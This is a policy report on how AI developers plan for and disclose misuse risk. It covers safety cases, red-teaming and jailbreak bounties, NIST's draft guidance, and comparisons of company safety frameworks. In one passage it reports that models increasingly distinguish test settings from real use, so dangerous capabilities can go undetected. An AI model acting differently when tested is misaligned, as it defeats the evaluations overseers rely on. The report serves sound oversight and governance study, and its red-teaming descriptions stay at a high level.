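# Public disclosure of AI developers' plans for managing misuse risk

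## What a misuse-risk plan contains and who can see it

Companies that build the most capable AI models plan for the possibility that someone will deliberately use a model to cause serious harm, for example by making a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks. A developer's misuse-risk plan is everything it has decided, published or not, about how to identify, measure, reduce and respond to that risk. Governments and research bodies have issued general advice on such plans, and the largest developers publish company-wide policies, but companies mostly keep their detailed plans for particular models private. Outsiders who depend on the plans, such as businesses that buy AI services and officials who prepare for attacks, therefore judge them on partial evidence. People disagree about how much more developers should publish, because details that let outsiders check a safeguard may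 also let an attacker get around it or a competitor copy it.

### Misuse, accidents and loss of control

Misuse risk is how likely someone is to deliberately use an AI model to cause harm, and how severe that harm would be. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, separates malicious use from malfunctions and from systemic risks such as job losses. Malfunctions include a model giving a well-meaning user wrong medical advice, and a scenario the report calls loss of control, in which a model operates outside anyone's control. In neither case did a person set out to do harm with the model, so the remedies differ from those for misuse. For example, a developer can ban a would-be attacker's account, but a ban won't fix a model that misleads honest customers.

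The US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, limited its draft guidance, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), to deliberate harm to public safety or national security, leaving out accidents. The guidance considers only marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to what a malicious person could already do without it. The institute stressed that marginal risk does not depend on the model alone. An attack usually requires a chain of tasks, of which a model may help with only a few, and controls on physical materials may matter more than anything the model can explain. A developer therefore cannot describe a model's misuse risk with test scores alone.

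### One plan, step by step

A hypothetical plan is the easiest to follow from end to end. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes an imaginary developer that wants to offer an AI assistant through an online service it controls. The developer must build a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the assistant does not raise the risk of large-scale harm above a threshold T.

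A misuse-risk plan starts with a threat profile, which describes who might misuse the model, for what task, by what steps and with what harm. In the example, the profile describes a novice with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. An attempt counts only if the novice works on it for more than two weeks. Specialists then narrow a broad field to a particular pathway, for example from offensive hacking to writing a computer virus. The rest of the plan depends on these choices. Evidence that safeguards stop a lone novice is weak evidence that they would stop a well-funded state laboratory, and the developer must argue separately that the assistant creates no serious risk outside the chosen pathway.

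The developer next tests the model's capabilities, using a version that answers every request. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) explains this order. If the model fails at tasks that stand in for the dangerous ones, the developer can argue that it lacks the ability to cause the harm and doesn't need heightened protections. Once the model has the ability, the developer has to rely on safeguards instead. The argument from a failed test depends on the test being reliable, however. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish test settings from real use, so a dangerous capability can go unnoticed before release.

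The imaginary developer's model has the capability, so the developer chooses safeguards. It trains the model to refuse harmful requests and runs classifiers, smaller programs that block dangerous text, on the user's input and the model's answer. It checks customers' identities, bans accounts after repeated suspicious requests and reports the worst cases to the authorities. It also pays outsiders who report jailbreaks, which are requests phrased to get past the model's protections, and it updates the model and its classifiers every 24 hours to fix newly found weaknesses.

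Residual risk, the misuse risk that remains with the safeguards in place, is the hardest part to estimate. Clymer and colleagues propose that the developer hire a red team, people who try to defeat the safeguards, and record how many harmful requests each member gets answered and how long that takes. The developer grades each answer from 0, no help, to 1, as helpful as the unprotected model. Bans would interrupt the work, so the developer lets red-teamers continue and adds the delay a ban would have caused to their recorded time. A separate team measures that delay by trying to get past the identity checks.

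The developer then converts time into risk. For each length of time *t*, it estimates the share of novices *w(t)* who would spend that long on an attempt, and the probability *p(t)* that they would succeed. With *N* attempts a year, the expected number of successes is

*N × Σ w(t) × p(t)*

summed over the possible lengths of time. The developer works this out for a world without the assistant and for a world with the safeguarded assistant, and the difference is the added risk.

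As an invented example, suppose 200 people a year make an attempt, and half give up after one month and the other half after six. Without the assistant, nobody succeeds in one month and 0.1% succeed in six, which gives 0.1 successes a year. An assistant with no safeguards raises the two probabilities to 0.2% and 1%, or 1.2 successes a year. Safeguards use up so much of the novices' time that the probabilities fall to zero and 0.2%, or 0.2 successes a year. The safeguarded assistant therefore adds 0.1 successes a year, or one every ten years. The developer multiplies that rate by the harm of a single success and compares the result with T. The inputs are uncertain and come partly from surveys of specialists. If the true number of attempts is 2,000, the added risk is ten times as large.

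If the comparison puts the risk above T, the developer does not deploy. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) applies the same logic through paired thresholds. When a measure of capability reaches a set level, a measure of the safeguards' strength must reach a matching level, and if it cannot, the developer halts development until it can. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) advises deploying in small or reversible ways before large or irreversible ones. Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, is irreversible, since the developer cannot recall them and users can strip out the safeguards.

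After release, the developer keeps monitoring and stays ready to respond. In the example, the red team keeps looking for weaknesses, using black markets and social media as a real attacker would, and the developer strengthens the safeguards or restricts access before the estimated risk passes T. This works only if the developer reacts faster than the risk grows. Clymer and colleagues assume the reaction takes a month, a figure they call arbitrary, and require an estimate of how bad things could get in that month if the safeguards suddenly stopped working. The UK government suggested that companies rehearse withdrawing a model and decide in advance who can approve a withdrawal.

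Real plans are less exact than this one. Bengio and colleagues found that developers' published policies typically lack explicit quantitative risk thresholds, and Campos and colleagues argue that no developer states its risk tolerance in the form they recommend. Developers set their tolerance implicitly through the safeguards they choose, and most outsiders cannot infer it from those choices. Publishing fuller plans would not by itself reveal the risk tolerance of a developer that has never set it as a number.

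### Three layers and four audiences

Dividing the plan by how specific its contents are makes disclosure easier to discuss. The UK government separated information about a company's general processes from information about a particular model. The settings and procedures that run the safeguards day to day need a third category, because they are the most useful to an attacker.

| Layer | What it holds | Examples from the hypothetical plan | What the public usually sees |
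|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The company-wide policy on which capabilities trigger which protections | The threshold T; the rule against deploying above it | The whole document, from leading developers |
| Model-specific plan | The threats, tests, safeguards and release decision for one model | The novice profile; the red team's results; the estimate of residual risk | Parts, mostly in the system card published with the model |
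| Operating detail | Detection thresholds, staffing, security architecture and similar settings | How many suspicious requests lead to a ban; which jailbreaks still work | Very little |

The lines between these categories are blurry. A developer's practice of banning accounts belongs in the model-specific plan, while the exact number of blocked requests that triggers a ban is operating detail, but a single paragraph of an internal document can easily contain both.

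The UK government suggested different levels of disclosure for different readers. Governments would receive complete information, with the most sensitive parts going directly to security agencies. Independent reviewers, such as testers and auditors, may need much of the same material, depending on the case. Customers who build on a model need to know which uses the developer forbids. Other developers can learn from general lessons about risk assessment, which companies share more readily than facts about a particular model. For the public, the government proposed summaries of how the company assesses and reduces risk, what its evaluations found, and what incidents occurred.

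The government's document advised companies to redact commercially sensitive information and details that expose a model's vulnerabilities or spread dangerous capabilities. It made an exception for safety-relevant details if publishing them would reduce the risk enough. It also warned that overly strict procedures for deciding what to share would result in too little transparency, and suggested that an independent expert panel could oversee these decisions. The advice was not binding, and the government presented it as a set of emerging practices from which companies could choose.

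### What "most plans are private" means

Some layers of misuse-risk plans are mostly private, but leading developers publish their safety frameworks. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish theirs.

Model-specific plans are partly public. Developers now commonly release a system card with test results and basic facts about the model's training and limitations. Readers may learn from the card that a model triggered heightened safeguards, but not enough to reconstruct the estimate of residual risk. Developers publish almost no operating detail, and what they say about their safeguards and monitoring varies widely between companies.

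The evidence on smaller developers is indirect. Firms such as Aleph Alpha, Pleias and LINAGORA had signed the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI by December 2025, yet none is among the 12 companies whose frameworks Bengio and colleagues compare. A company missing from that comparison may still have published something, but many smaller developers probably publish none of the three layers.

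A developer could withhold a plan from the public and still show it to a government or an auditor, which might be the best arrangement for some operating details. But Bengio and colleagues report that policymakers also have limited access to information about how developers test for emerging risks, monitor them and judge whether their safeguards work.

### How publication began

Governments first obtained these documents by asking for them. In September 2023 Michelle Donelan, then the UK's Technology Secretary, asked leading companies to set out their safety policies before the UK's AI safety summit on 1 and 2 November. The UK government specified nine areas, including preventing and monitoring misuse. The answers appeared on 27 October. The government counted six companies in its press release, *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, but its policy page lists a seventh,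 Inflection.

The request produced a set of company statements but no lasting duty to publish. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, the UK and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies from the United States, Europe, the Middle East and Asia had made voluntary commitments. AGORA's archive of AI governance documents contains the full text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The companies undertook to set thresholds for intolerable risk, to explain how they would keep risks below them, and to hold back a model if they could not. They also promised to publish a safety framework by the following summit, in France in February 2025. Bengio and colleagues' comparison of company frameworks includes ten of the 16 signatories, but not IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute or Zhipu.

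The commitments set a deadline only for the framework. A broader paragraph commits the companies to disclose publicly how they carry out their promises, unless doing so would increase risk or would expose commercially sensitive material "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". Under the commitments, companies should still share withheld details with trusted actors, such as their home governments, "as appropriate".

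The exceptions to the transparency promise apply only "insofar as" disclosure would do disproportionate damage, so a company with one sensitive paragraph has a reason to remove that paragraph but not to withhold the whole document. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* goes a little too far when it describes the promise as limited because companies need not provide any information where an exception applies. A greater weakness is that the company holding the information weighs the damage against the benefit to society, and the commitments name no outside body to check the result.

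## What the United States' draft guidance asks developers to plan and disclose

In the Seoul commitments, companies promised to be open about how they manage risk but did not agree on how much detail to give which readers. The U.S. AI Safety Institute took up that question in NIST AI 800-1, its draft guidance on misuse risk. The guidance lists what developers should document at each step of their work, but it leaves them to decide how much of that record to make public.

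### Two drafts and no final version

The institute released a first draft in July 2024 and a second on 15 January 2025. In between, more than 70 experts from industry, universities and civil society sent comments, according to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. The institute then added appendices on chemical and biological misuse and on cyber misuse, adapted the advice for developers who publish their models' weights, and wrote new advice for other firms in the supply chain. Comments on the second draft closed on 15 March 2025.

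NIST seems to have neither finished nor withdrawn the guidance. In March 2026, NIST's *Guidelines* (2024), the web page that lists the institute's advice, still showed a second public draft and a comment deadline that had passed a year earlier. This is weak evidence, since the page may not have been kept up to date, but NIST's news list in June 2026 also had nothing later on the document. The draft has also lost part of its legal basis, because NIST wrote it partly to carry out Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked five days after the second draft came out.

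The institute has changed its name, apparently twice. It first became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), still within NIST. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) describes CAISI as industry's main contact in the US government for AI testing and best practices. Later in 2026, an executive order directed agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". By October, ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* referred to NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* uses the new name for the body given instructions in the White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan. That body was CAISI, so CAISSI is most likely now responsible for the draft.

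NIST has meanwhile moved on to related subjects. It took comments until March 2026 on NIST AI 800-2, a draft about automated tests of language models. In July 2026 it released a draft called "Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation" and took comments on it until September, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026). That draft covers how to describe models and datasets to the public, which is only a small part of a misuse-risk plan.

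In October, NIST and two security agencies published ten voluntary practices for incidents in which AI agents take significant actions that nobody told them to take. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the agencies' definition excludes actions directed by an adversary, so it also excludes most misuse. The closest thing to a successor to NIST AI 800-1 is a planned revision of NIST's general guide to incident response. MeriTalk reports that NIST is considering a part on misuse and malfunction, but a guide to handling incidents would not cover how developers should plan before a release, so NIST AI 800-1 remains the text to read on that.

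### The seven objectives

The second draft sets seven objectives for a developer:

1. **Identify potential misuse risk.** Before building the model, the developer predicts its capabilities from similar models already in use, writes threat profiles and assesses the risk in each.
2. **Plan to manage misuse risk.** The developer decides which safeguards each expected capability calls for, and sets aside the time and resources to build them.
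3. **Protect the model from unauthorized access.** If theft would create serious misuse risk, the developer secures the weights against outsiders and its own staff.
4. **Measure misuse risk.** The developer tests what the model can do and has red teams attack the safeguards.
5. **Mitigate misuse risk before deployment.** The developer puts safeguards in place, assesses the residual risk, and changes or delays the release if that risk is too high.
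6. **Monitor and respond to misuse.** The developer watches for misuse, prepares for incidents and protects people who report problems.
7. **Disclose misuse risk management practices.** The developer informs the public and other organisations about how it handles misuse risk.

Under each objective the institute suggests practices, and for each practice it gives recommendations and a list of documentation. All of this is voluntary, and a developer may use a different practice. It can then keep a similar record and explain why that practice works at least as well. The institute also concedes that developers may not be able to fully meet some objectives given the current state of the science, in part because safeguards are often brittle and methods for testing them are new.

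### Planning: from capability to safeguard

Objective 2 comes closest to what most people would call a plan. Suppose a developer expects its next model to find unknown flaws in widely used software. Under the first practice, it decides in advance which safeguards that ability requires, perhaps identity checks for security researchers and a classifier that blocks working attack code for everyone else. It weighs the costs and benefits of these safeguards, compares the risk with its own tolerance, and presents evidence that the safeguards are adequate. It reassesses whether they fit the model's capabilities as tests and real use provide new evidence. The documentation consists of the developer's criteria for choosing the safeguards and its argument that they suffice.

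The second practice is to turn this into an organisational plan with resources and dates. The developer in the example would schedule the research to build its classifier, plan how to secure the weights, set out how it will test the model and decide whether to release it, and prepare to look for misuse after release. It would also record the specific steps it will take if later measurements suggest the safeguards are inadequate.

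Outsiders would probably want to see those steps more than any other part of the plan. A developer that writes them down early commits itself before it knows the test results and before a launch date is close. However, Objective 2 contains no advice to publish them, so whether anyone outside the company reads them depends on Objective 7.

### Disclosure: each recommendation and its limit

Objective 7 recommends three practices. The developer publishes transparency reports and updates them regularly, such as with each major version of the model. It shares more detailed information about its risk management with other developers and with businesses that deploy the model. It also defines which events count as incidents of misuse, then reports them. Most of the recommendations include a limit, either in the same sentence or in a note.

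| What the developer should share | With whom | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Methods and results of tests, before and after release | The public | Detail about data and methods must not introduce risks to public safety |
| Safeguards, and how they apply across the channels through which people get the model | The public | The detail must not make the safeguards ineffective |
| Training data that bears on misuse risk | The public | "When possible" |
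| Steps that businesses building on the model should take | The public | None |
| How the developer assesses risk and decides on releases | The public | "Relevant details" only |
| Detailed risk-management practices | Other developers, deployers and others in the supply chain | "As appropriate" |
| Threat profiles | The supply chain and the public | A footnote on sensitive profiles |
| Verified incidents of misuse | Incident databases, other developers and similar third parties | The developer first considers the benefits and risks of disclosure |

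The draft limits disclosure of test methods more strictly than disclosure of safeguards. Read literally, it excludes any detail about test methods that adds any risk at all, whereas a developer could publish a detail that weakens a safeguard a little but leaves it effective. The institute limited disclosure of test data and methods but not of results, so a developer that follows the text closely should report how its model did even when it withholds the test questions.

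For incidents and threat profiles, the institute told developers to weigh the benefits of disclosure against its risks. Its limit on disclosing test methods is stricter and accepts no added risk, so the two tests can lead to different decisions. For example, a description of how testers got the best performance out of a model might help an attacker slightly and help outside researchers a great deal. A developer that weighs benefits against risks would publish it, while one that accepts no added risk would withhold it. The institute did not explain why it used a strict test for methods and a balancing test for incidents and threat profiles.

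### Documentation lists and sensitive details

The documentation lists are more demanding than the transparency reports. For tests of capability, they include the tasks, the results, a representative part of the datasets and enough detail for someone else to repeat the tests. For red-teaming, they include the team's expertise, time and access to the model, and a high-level summary of how successful the team was. For a release decision, they include the developer's reasons for judging that it had managed the risk adequately. A complete set of these documents would contain most of the developer's plan for that model.

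The institute described the lists as examples of records that a developer can keep for itself or share outside, and did not say that the public should receive all of them. It said that a developer may need to "calibrate the amount and type of information shared externally" when details are sensitive, and gave the example of sharing them only with national security authorities. A developer could therefore have excellent documentation and publish none of the sensitive parts. The main text does not define "sensitive".

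By contrast, the institute treats the lists as a minimum in its recommendation to share detailed practices. It says developers should share at least as much detail as the lists describe with others in the supply chain, which it defines broadly enough to include auditors, universities and government agencies. But the practice as a whole applies only "as appropriate", so developers can share less when they judge that sharing would be inappropriate.

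In a footnote to those words, the institute says it wants developers to share threat profiles with each other and with the public, so that every company doesn't have to start from nothing. It makes an exception for classified or highly sensitive information that is not widely known, and asks developers to consider the trade-offs when deciding whom to share with and how much detail to give. This is more useful than a flat exemption, because a developer could tell the public that it worries about a lone novice with a small budget, and tell only government specialists the exact step at which the model helps most.

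### What changed between the drafts

The two main limits, on test methods and on safeguards, have nearly the same wording in both drafts. Other passages on disclosure changed, some toward more disclosure and some toward less.

In its first draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute described documentation as information that developers could share with the public or with selected parties. The second draft added internal record-keeping as a purpose, along with the advice to calibrate. It also removed the strategies that a red team had tried, which would interest an attacker as much as an auditor, from the list of what the record of the exercise should contain.

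Outsiders lose most from the changes to the practice on sharing risk-management information. In 2024 its stated aim was accountability, and the institute wanted recipients to be independent of the developer and able to hold it to account, "such as by disclosing risk management deficiencies publicly". In 2025 the institute changed the stated aim to advancing the science of AI safety and dropped the requirement that recipients be independent. The second draft adds a record of possible deficiencies in a developer's risk management, and of errors in its disclosures, but the institute marked that record "for internal use".

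The institute's first draft also asked developers to set a threshold of unacceptable risk for each threat profile and include the thresholds in their documentation, which would have given readers numbers to check. The second draft instead asks developers to match safeguards to capabilities. A developer should still record why it judged a release to be within its own risk tolerance, but the documentation no longer includes the thresholds. Schuett, Williams and colleagues (2024), researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, reasonably argued in their comments on the first draft that estimates of risk are still too unreliable to base release decisions on. They preferred thresholds based on capabilities, which developers can measure more dependably. They wanted the institute to recommend such thresholds explicitly, but the second draft's main text leaves each developer to choose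 its own procedure and criteria.

Some of the changes would increase disclosure. The institute now asks developers to include post-release test results and roadmaps for safety and security improvements in their transparency reports. It also added advice to share threat profiles with the public and incident reports with other developers.

NIST's 2024 request for comments included a question about confidentiality. The second draft partly answers it with new calibration advice and a new footnote on threat profiles, but neither mentions trade secrets. A company could read "sensitive" as covering anything a competitor would like to know, while a critic could limit it to information that endangers the public. Schuett and colleagues had offered clearer wording for safety cases, saying that developers should publish as much as they can without disclosing proprietary information or creating risks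 to public safety, and give fuller versions to evaluators, regulators and businesses that build on the model.

### Could two developers publish very different amounts?

Two hypothetical developers, Alder and Birch, have equally capable models and identical safeguards. Alder publishes 60 pages, in which it outlines its threat profiles, gives the score and method for each test, describes every layer of its safeguards and reports how often the red team got through. Birch publishes four pages. It says it tested for biological and cyber misuse, gives the overall results, says it trains the model to refuse and monitors its use, and lists precautions for business customers. It keeps everything else in internal files, except for a few items it sends to a national security agency.

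Birch can cite wording in the guidance to defend nearly every omission. It left out its test methods because they might introduce risk, and the details of its safeguards because attackers would study them. It decided that describing its training data was not possible. It treated its threat profiles as highly sensitive, and it defined reportable incidents so narrowly that it had none to report. The same grounds would not justify leaving out the test results or the advice to customers, because the institute attached no limit to either. Even for those, Birch could reply that the guidance is voluntary and that the institute accepts that some practices don't suit every context.

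So both companies can claim to follow the guidance, but Birch's claim is weaker. The institute asked developers to give as much detail about test methods and safeguards as they safely can, which is a high standard. If Alder has published the same kind of detail about a similar model and nobody has used it to cause harm, Birch's fears look exaggerated. The two may still differ in good faith, since Birch may expect a state's hackers to read its report while Alder has a lone novice in mind.

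Nobody outside Birch can tell whether it withheld information out of caution or evasion. The guidance does not name anyone to review the decision to withhold, and it does not recommend that developers list what they left out or why. The only record it suggests about sharing is a summary of who received information and what type they received.

### Calls for precision and the case for flexibility

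Several commenters noticed a gap between the records developers would keep and those they would share. In March 2025 the Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) asked NIST to clarify which documentation developers should share beyond the public reports. The group, which supported more government involvement in AI safety, also wanted companies to decide what level of risk is unacceptable before measuring it. Otherwise, a company could choose a risk tolerance that fits its results.

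The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2025), a civil liberties group, warned that vague, high-level documents often fail in their purpose, and asked the institute to state the reason for each document it recommends. A record for a company's own engineers needs a different form from a report for outsiders. CDT also suggested that developers write documents with the people who will use them and let those people comment on the result. On this view, Birch's four pages might serve its customers but be useless to a researcher who wants to check its tests. The guidance gives no way to say which of these readers the report was for.

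The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), a trade association of nearly 400 companies, pointed out that many of the practices had no technical standards behind them. SIIA (2024) asked the institute to supply technical guidance for each practice and to label a practice "aspirational" where none exists. The label would help readers of a report with little detail tell a developer that skipped an established test from one that had no established test to run. It would also give developers an easy excuse for not following a practice for as long as the label stayed in place.

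Omaar (2024) wrote *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank affiliated with the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF). She asked the institute to separate predictable risks, such as those in drug development, from risks that depend on context, such as those from chatbots. The distinction affects disclosure because guidance can name the tests a developer should report when specialists can describe a danger in advance, but a developer may have little to report until people start using the product if the danger depends on what a customer builds. Omaar also asked for advice suited to both open and closed models. The second draft's added appendices and changes for open models go some way towards meeting both requests.

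SIIA made the fullest case for keeping the guidance flexible. It argued that models differ in architecture, training and openness, so a rule written for a chatbot that a company hosts itself may make no sense for weights that anyone can download. It also said that lawmakers borrow from NIST, citing Colorado's AI law, and feared that other governments would turn voluntary suggestions into obligations that developers could not meet. It expected companies to hesitate over releases if their own reports exposed them to legal liability. The International Center for Law & Economics called the first draft's approach to risk overly restrictive and warned that it could stifle innovation.

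SIIA also criticized the limits on disclosure, calling them "overly broad". It argued that published descriptions of misuse risks and how a developer manages them could give attackers a roadmap. The institute wrote the limits to prevent this, so the objection holds only if developers would apply them badly, in which case clearer limits would help more than looser ones.

Schuett and colleagues took a position between the two camps. They estimated in 2024 that at least 180 released models met the measurable parts of the draft's definition, such as size and training method, though few if any posed serious risks. They recommended light versions of the practices for most developers and the full set for models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They also wanted the institute to keep some ambiguity about which models the guidance covers, because nobody yet knows which ones are dangerous.

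The strongest reason for flexibility is that the science is young. That is a good reason not to prescribe a single test for biological risk or one acceptable level of danger, but it has little bearing on whether a company should tell people what it is withholding. Schuett and colleagues proposed that each developer summarise what it will share, with whom, and what it will not share. Birch could write such a summary in an afternoon without revealing any of its safeguards' settings, and readers would then know what to ask about. SIIA's worry about liability would remain, since a regulator or an opposing lawyer could also use a list of withheld subjects to decide where to look.

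## What developers publish about misuse

Several outside groups have compared what developers choose to publish. Few safety frameworks are detailed enough for readers to check, and developers disclose even less about how well a particular model's safeguards work.

### Twelve frameworks and what they share

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed policies of this kind in 2023 and now tracks them. In December 2025, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) listed 12 companies with a published framework: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. According to MLex's *More companies publishing frontier AI safety frameworks, report shows* (2025), the total more than doubled during 2025. Because METR had already counted 12 in March, most of that growth must have come in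 the first three months of the year, around the February deadline that companies had accepted in Seoul.

Four more companies have joined the original 16 signatories of the Seoul commitments. Six of the 20 had published no framework when METR compiled *Frontier AI Safety Policies*: 01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had summarised its existing practices without publishing a framework for severe risks, and Samsung had published one for AI that runs on its devices.

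All 12 companies with frameworks describe safeguards for deployed models, some form of oversight and a way to update the policy. Eleven cover the security of the model's weights. Nine set capability thresholds, nine give conditions for halting a deployment, and eight for halting development. Only seven commit to tests that try to draw out everything a model can do, without which a dangerous model can look safe.

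Ten of the 12 developers name both cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons among the risks they cover. Naver mentions biochemical weapons as an example of misuse, while Cohere focuses on malware and child sexual exploitation.

The thresholds for biological weapons partly describe a threat profile. OpenAI's "High" threshold applies to a model that meaningfully helps novices create a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. In the version METR quotes, Anthropic asks whether a model could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, make or obtain such weapons and use them. Google DeepMind asks whether a model would help people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI.

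Each company roughly describes the attackers it is worried about, but none of these definitions gives a figure for the attacker's budget or time, as Clymer and colleagues did in their hypothetical plan. The definitions use words like "meaningful" and "significantly", so an outsider who sees a test result can't tell whether the model has crossed the threshold and has to rely on the company's judgment.

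### How specific the frameworks are

METR recorded whether each element was present, which can hide large differences in detail. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at the non-profit SaferAI scored the same 12 companies on 65 criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They took their criteria from the framework by Campos and colleagues, which borrows from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process.

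A company could score from 0% (no mention) to 100% (an exemplary commitment) on each criterion. Two researchers divided the first round of scoring between them, and two others checked every score for consistency. The team published its reasons for all 780 scores, so readers can dispute any of them.

Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, just ahead of OpenAI at 33%. Cohere scored lowest, at 8%, and the median was 18%. The researchers deliberately chose a standard that no AI company yet meets, so the scores are less bad than they look. They also calculated that a company matching the best commitment any of the 12 had made on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. Much of the shortfall therefore comes from missing commitments that at least one competitor has made publicly.

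The scores for individual parts of a plan are more useful than the totals.

| Part of the plan | Highest scores | Other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Threat scenarios and how they lead to harm | Meta 41%, xAI 31% | 4% to 29% |
| Tests that match what real attackers could get from a model | OpenAI 90%, Anthropic and Microsoft 75% | Five at 0% |
| Openness about test results | Anthropic 77%, OpenAI and Microsoft 64% | As low as 0% |
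| Safeguards for each level of capability | Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind and OpenAI 50% | Mostly general lists |
| Evidence that the safeguards are strong enough | Six companies at 25% | Below 25% |
| How the company decides on a release | Six companies at 75% | xAI and Cohere 10% |
| Response to incidents | NVIDIA 75% | Five at 10% or below |

Companies are more specific about who makes a decision than about the evidence behind it. Disclosure is weakest on evidence that the safeguards work, which is the evidence that matters most for estimating residual risk. OpenAI lists possible tests of its safeguards but doesn't commit to running them. Meta commits to stress-testing safeguards, but only for models it is not considering for external release.

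METR found safeguards in all 12 frameworks, but many companies describe them in general terms. Amazon, Cohere, Meta, Microsoft and xAI list measures such as refusal training and monitoring without specifying which apply at each capability level. In the version that Stelling and colleagues scored, Anthropic detailed its standard protections but described the stronger set only through broad goals such as "defense in depth".

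The ranking warrants caution. Campos and Papadatos helped apply the standard they had proposed, and SaferAI disclosed that it had helped G42 write its framework, which came third. The researchers also gave lower scores for phrases like "we may" than for "we will". This makes sense if the purpose is accountability, because a company that says it "may" do something hasn't committed to doing it. But it also rewards companies for bold promises. Companies outside the five leading developers got the top score on 16 of the 65 criteria, and Stelling and colleagues suggest that such companies may face less pressure to carry out what they write.

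### Meta's threat scenarios

Meta scored highest for its account of how misuse could happen. In its framework, Meta starts from a catastrophic outcome and works back to scenarios that could produce it. One outcome is the spread of known, medium-impact biological and chemical weapons to people with low or moderate skill. In one scenario for this outcome, small groups of such people learn enough to succeed at complex biological or chemical work. In another, they can reliably carry out laboratory procedures. Meta lists separate outcomes for skilled groups that produce a weapon as dangerous as known agents, and for groups with extensive resources that develop a new one.

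For cyber misuse, Meta describes a scenario in which a model breaks into a large company's network without human help at any stage, for example to demand a ransom. The network follows best security practice, with every system patched and multi-factor authentication required to log in. Meta sets its risk thresholds by how much a model would contribute to a scenario. Meta says it will stop development if a model reaches the critical threshold and the company can't reduce the risk.

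This much detail lets outsiders find gaps. A hospital administrator might notice that Meta's cyberattack scenario assumes a well-defended network and ask whether the company also considers attacks on hospitals with outdated computers. A biologist could argue that the groups in the scenarios are too skilled or too small. The scenarios describe what attackers could do but leave out the laboratory steps, so they probably wouldn't help anyone carry out an attack.

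Like every other company in the study, Meta did not say how likely or severe each scenario is. Readers can't tell which scenarios worry Meta most, or whether it has focused its safeguards on the right ones.

### What companies promise to publish

Some frameworks include promises about later disclosures. For major releases, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its testing, its evaluations for each risk category and its reasons for deploying the model. Microsoft promises to publish a model's capabilities, limitations and risk classification, "with care taken to minimize information hazards" (harm that true information can do). Anthropic promises summaries for the public and fuller reports for its board. Google DeepMind aims to inform governments if a model reaches one of its critical levels and poses a material risk to public safety, but it doesn't commit to publishing its test results.

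xAI's wording shows how a company can keep control of both versions of a document. In its August 2025 framework, the company said it "may" give vetted outside testers or government agencies "unredacted versions" of what it publishes. The public should therefore expect redactions, but xAI has not committed to showing anyone else the full text.

All 12 companies scored zero on one criterion, a promise to let outside evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression. Readers therefore can't tell from the frameworks alone whether a developer influenced the contents of an outside evaluation. Companies can also break the promises they do make. xAI had committed in its framework to share evaluation results, but it released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card (also called a system card).

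Anthropic has published its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy since 2023 and added a second company-wide document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, in December 2025. Stelling and colleagues scored the voluntary policy because they found it more comprehensive. California can fine a large developer for violating its own published framework, so a company may have reason to make the framework it writes to comply with the law narrower than its voluntary policy. Reading both documents shows what Anthropic plans and which commitments appear only in the voluntary policy.

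### Revisions and weaker commitments

Companies revise their frameworks often, so a score can soon be out of date. Stelling and colleagues scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025. Anthropic released version 3.0 in February 2026, and METR's *Published company policies* lists versions up to 3.4.

Some revisions have removed information relevant to misuse. In version 2.0 of its framework, Google DeepMind listed the evidence it would use to monitor a model after release, including actual and attempted misuse, continued tests of its safeguards and updated threat models. In version 3.0, it replaced the list with the phrase "post-market monitoring". It also replaced two cyber thresholds that had numerical benchmarks with a single general definition. For biological and similar weapons, it had previously mentioned specific abilities, such as help with scientific protocols that have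 both peaceful and harmful uses, but it now refers to "uplift in reference scenarios", which readers can't apply without knowing the scenarios.

xAI made its promises weaker between February and August 2025. The earlier framework committed the company to have outsiders test its safeguards and to notify law enforcement immediately in some cases. The later one dropped the commitment on testing and said only that xAI "may notify" law enforcement.

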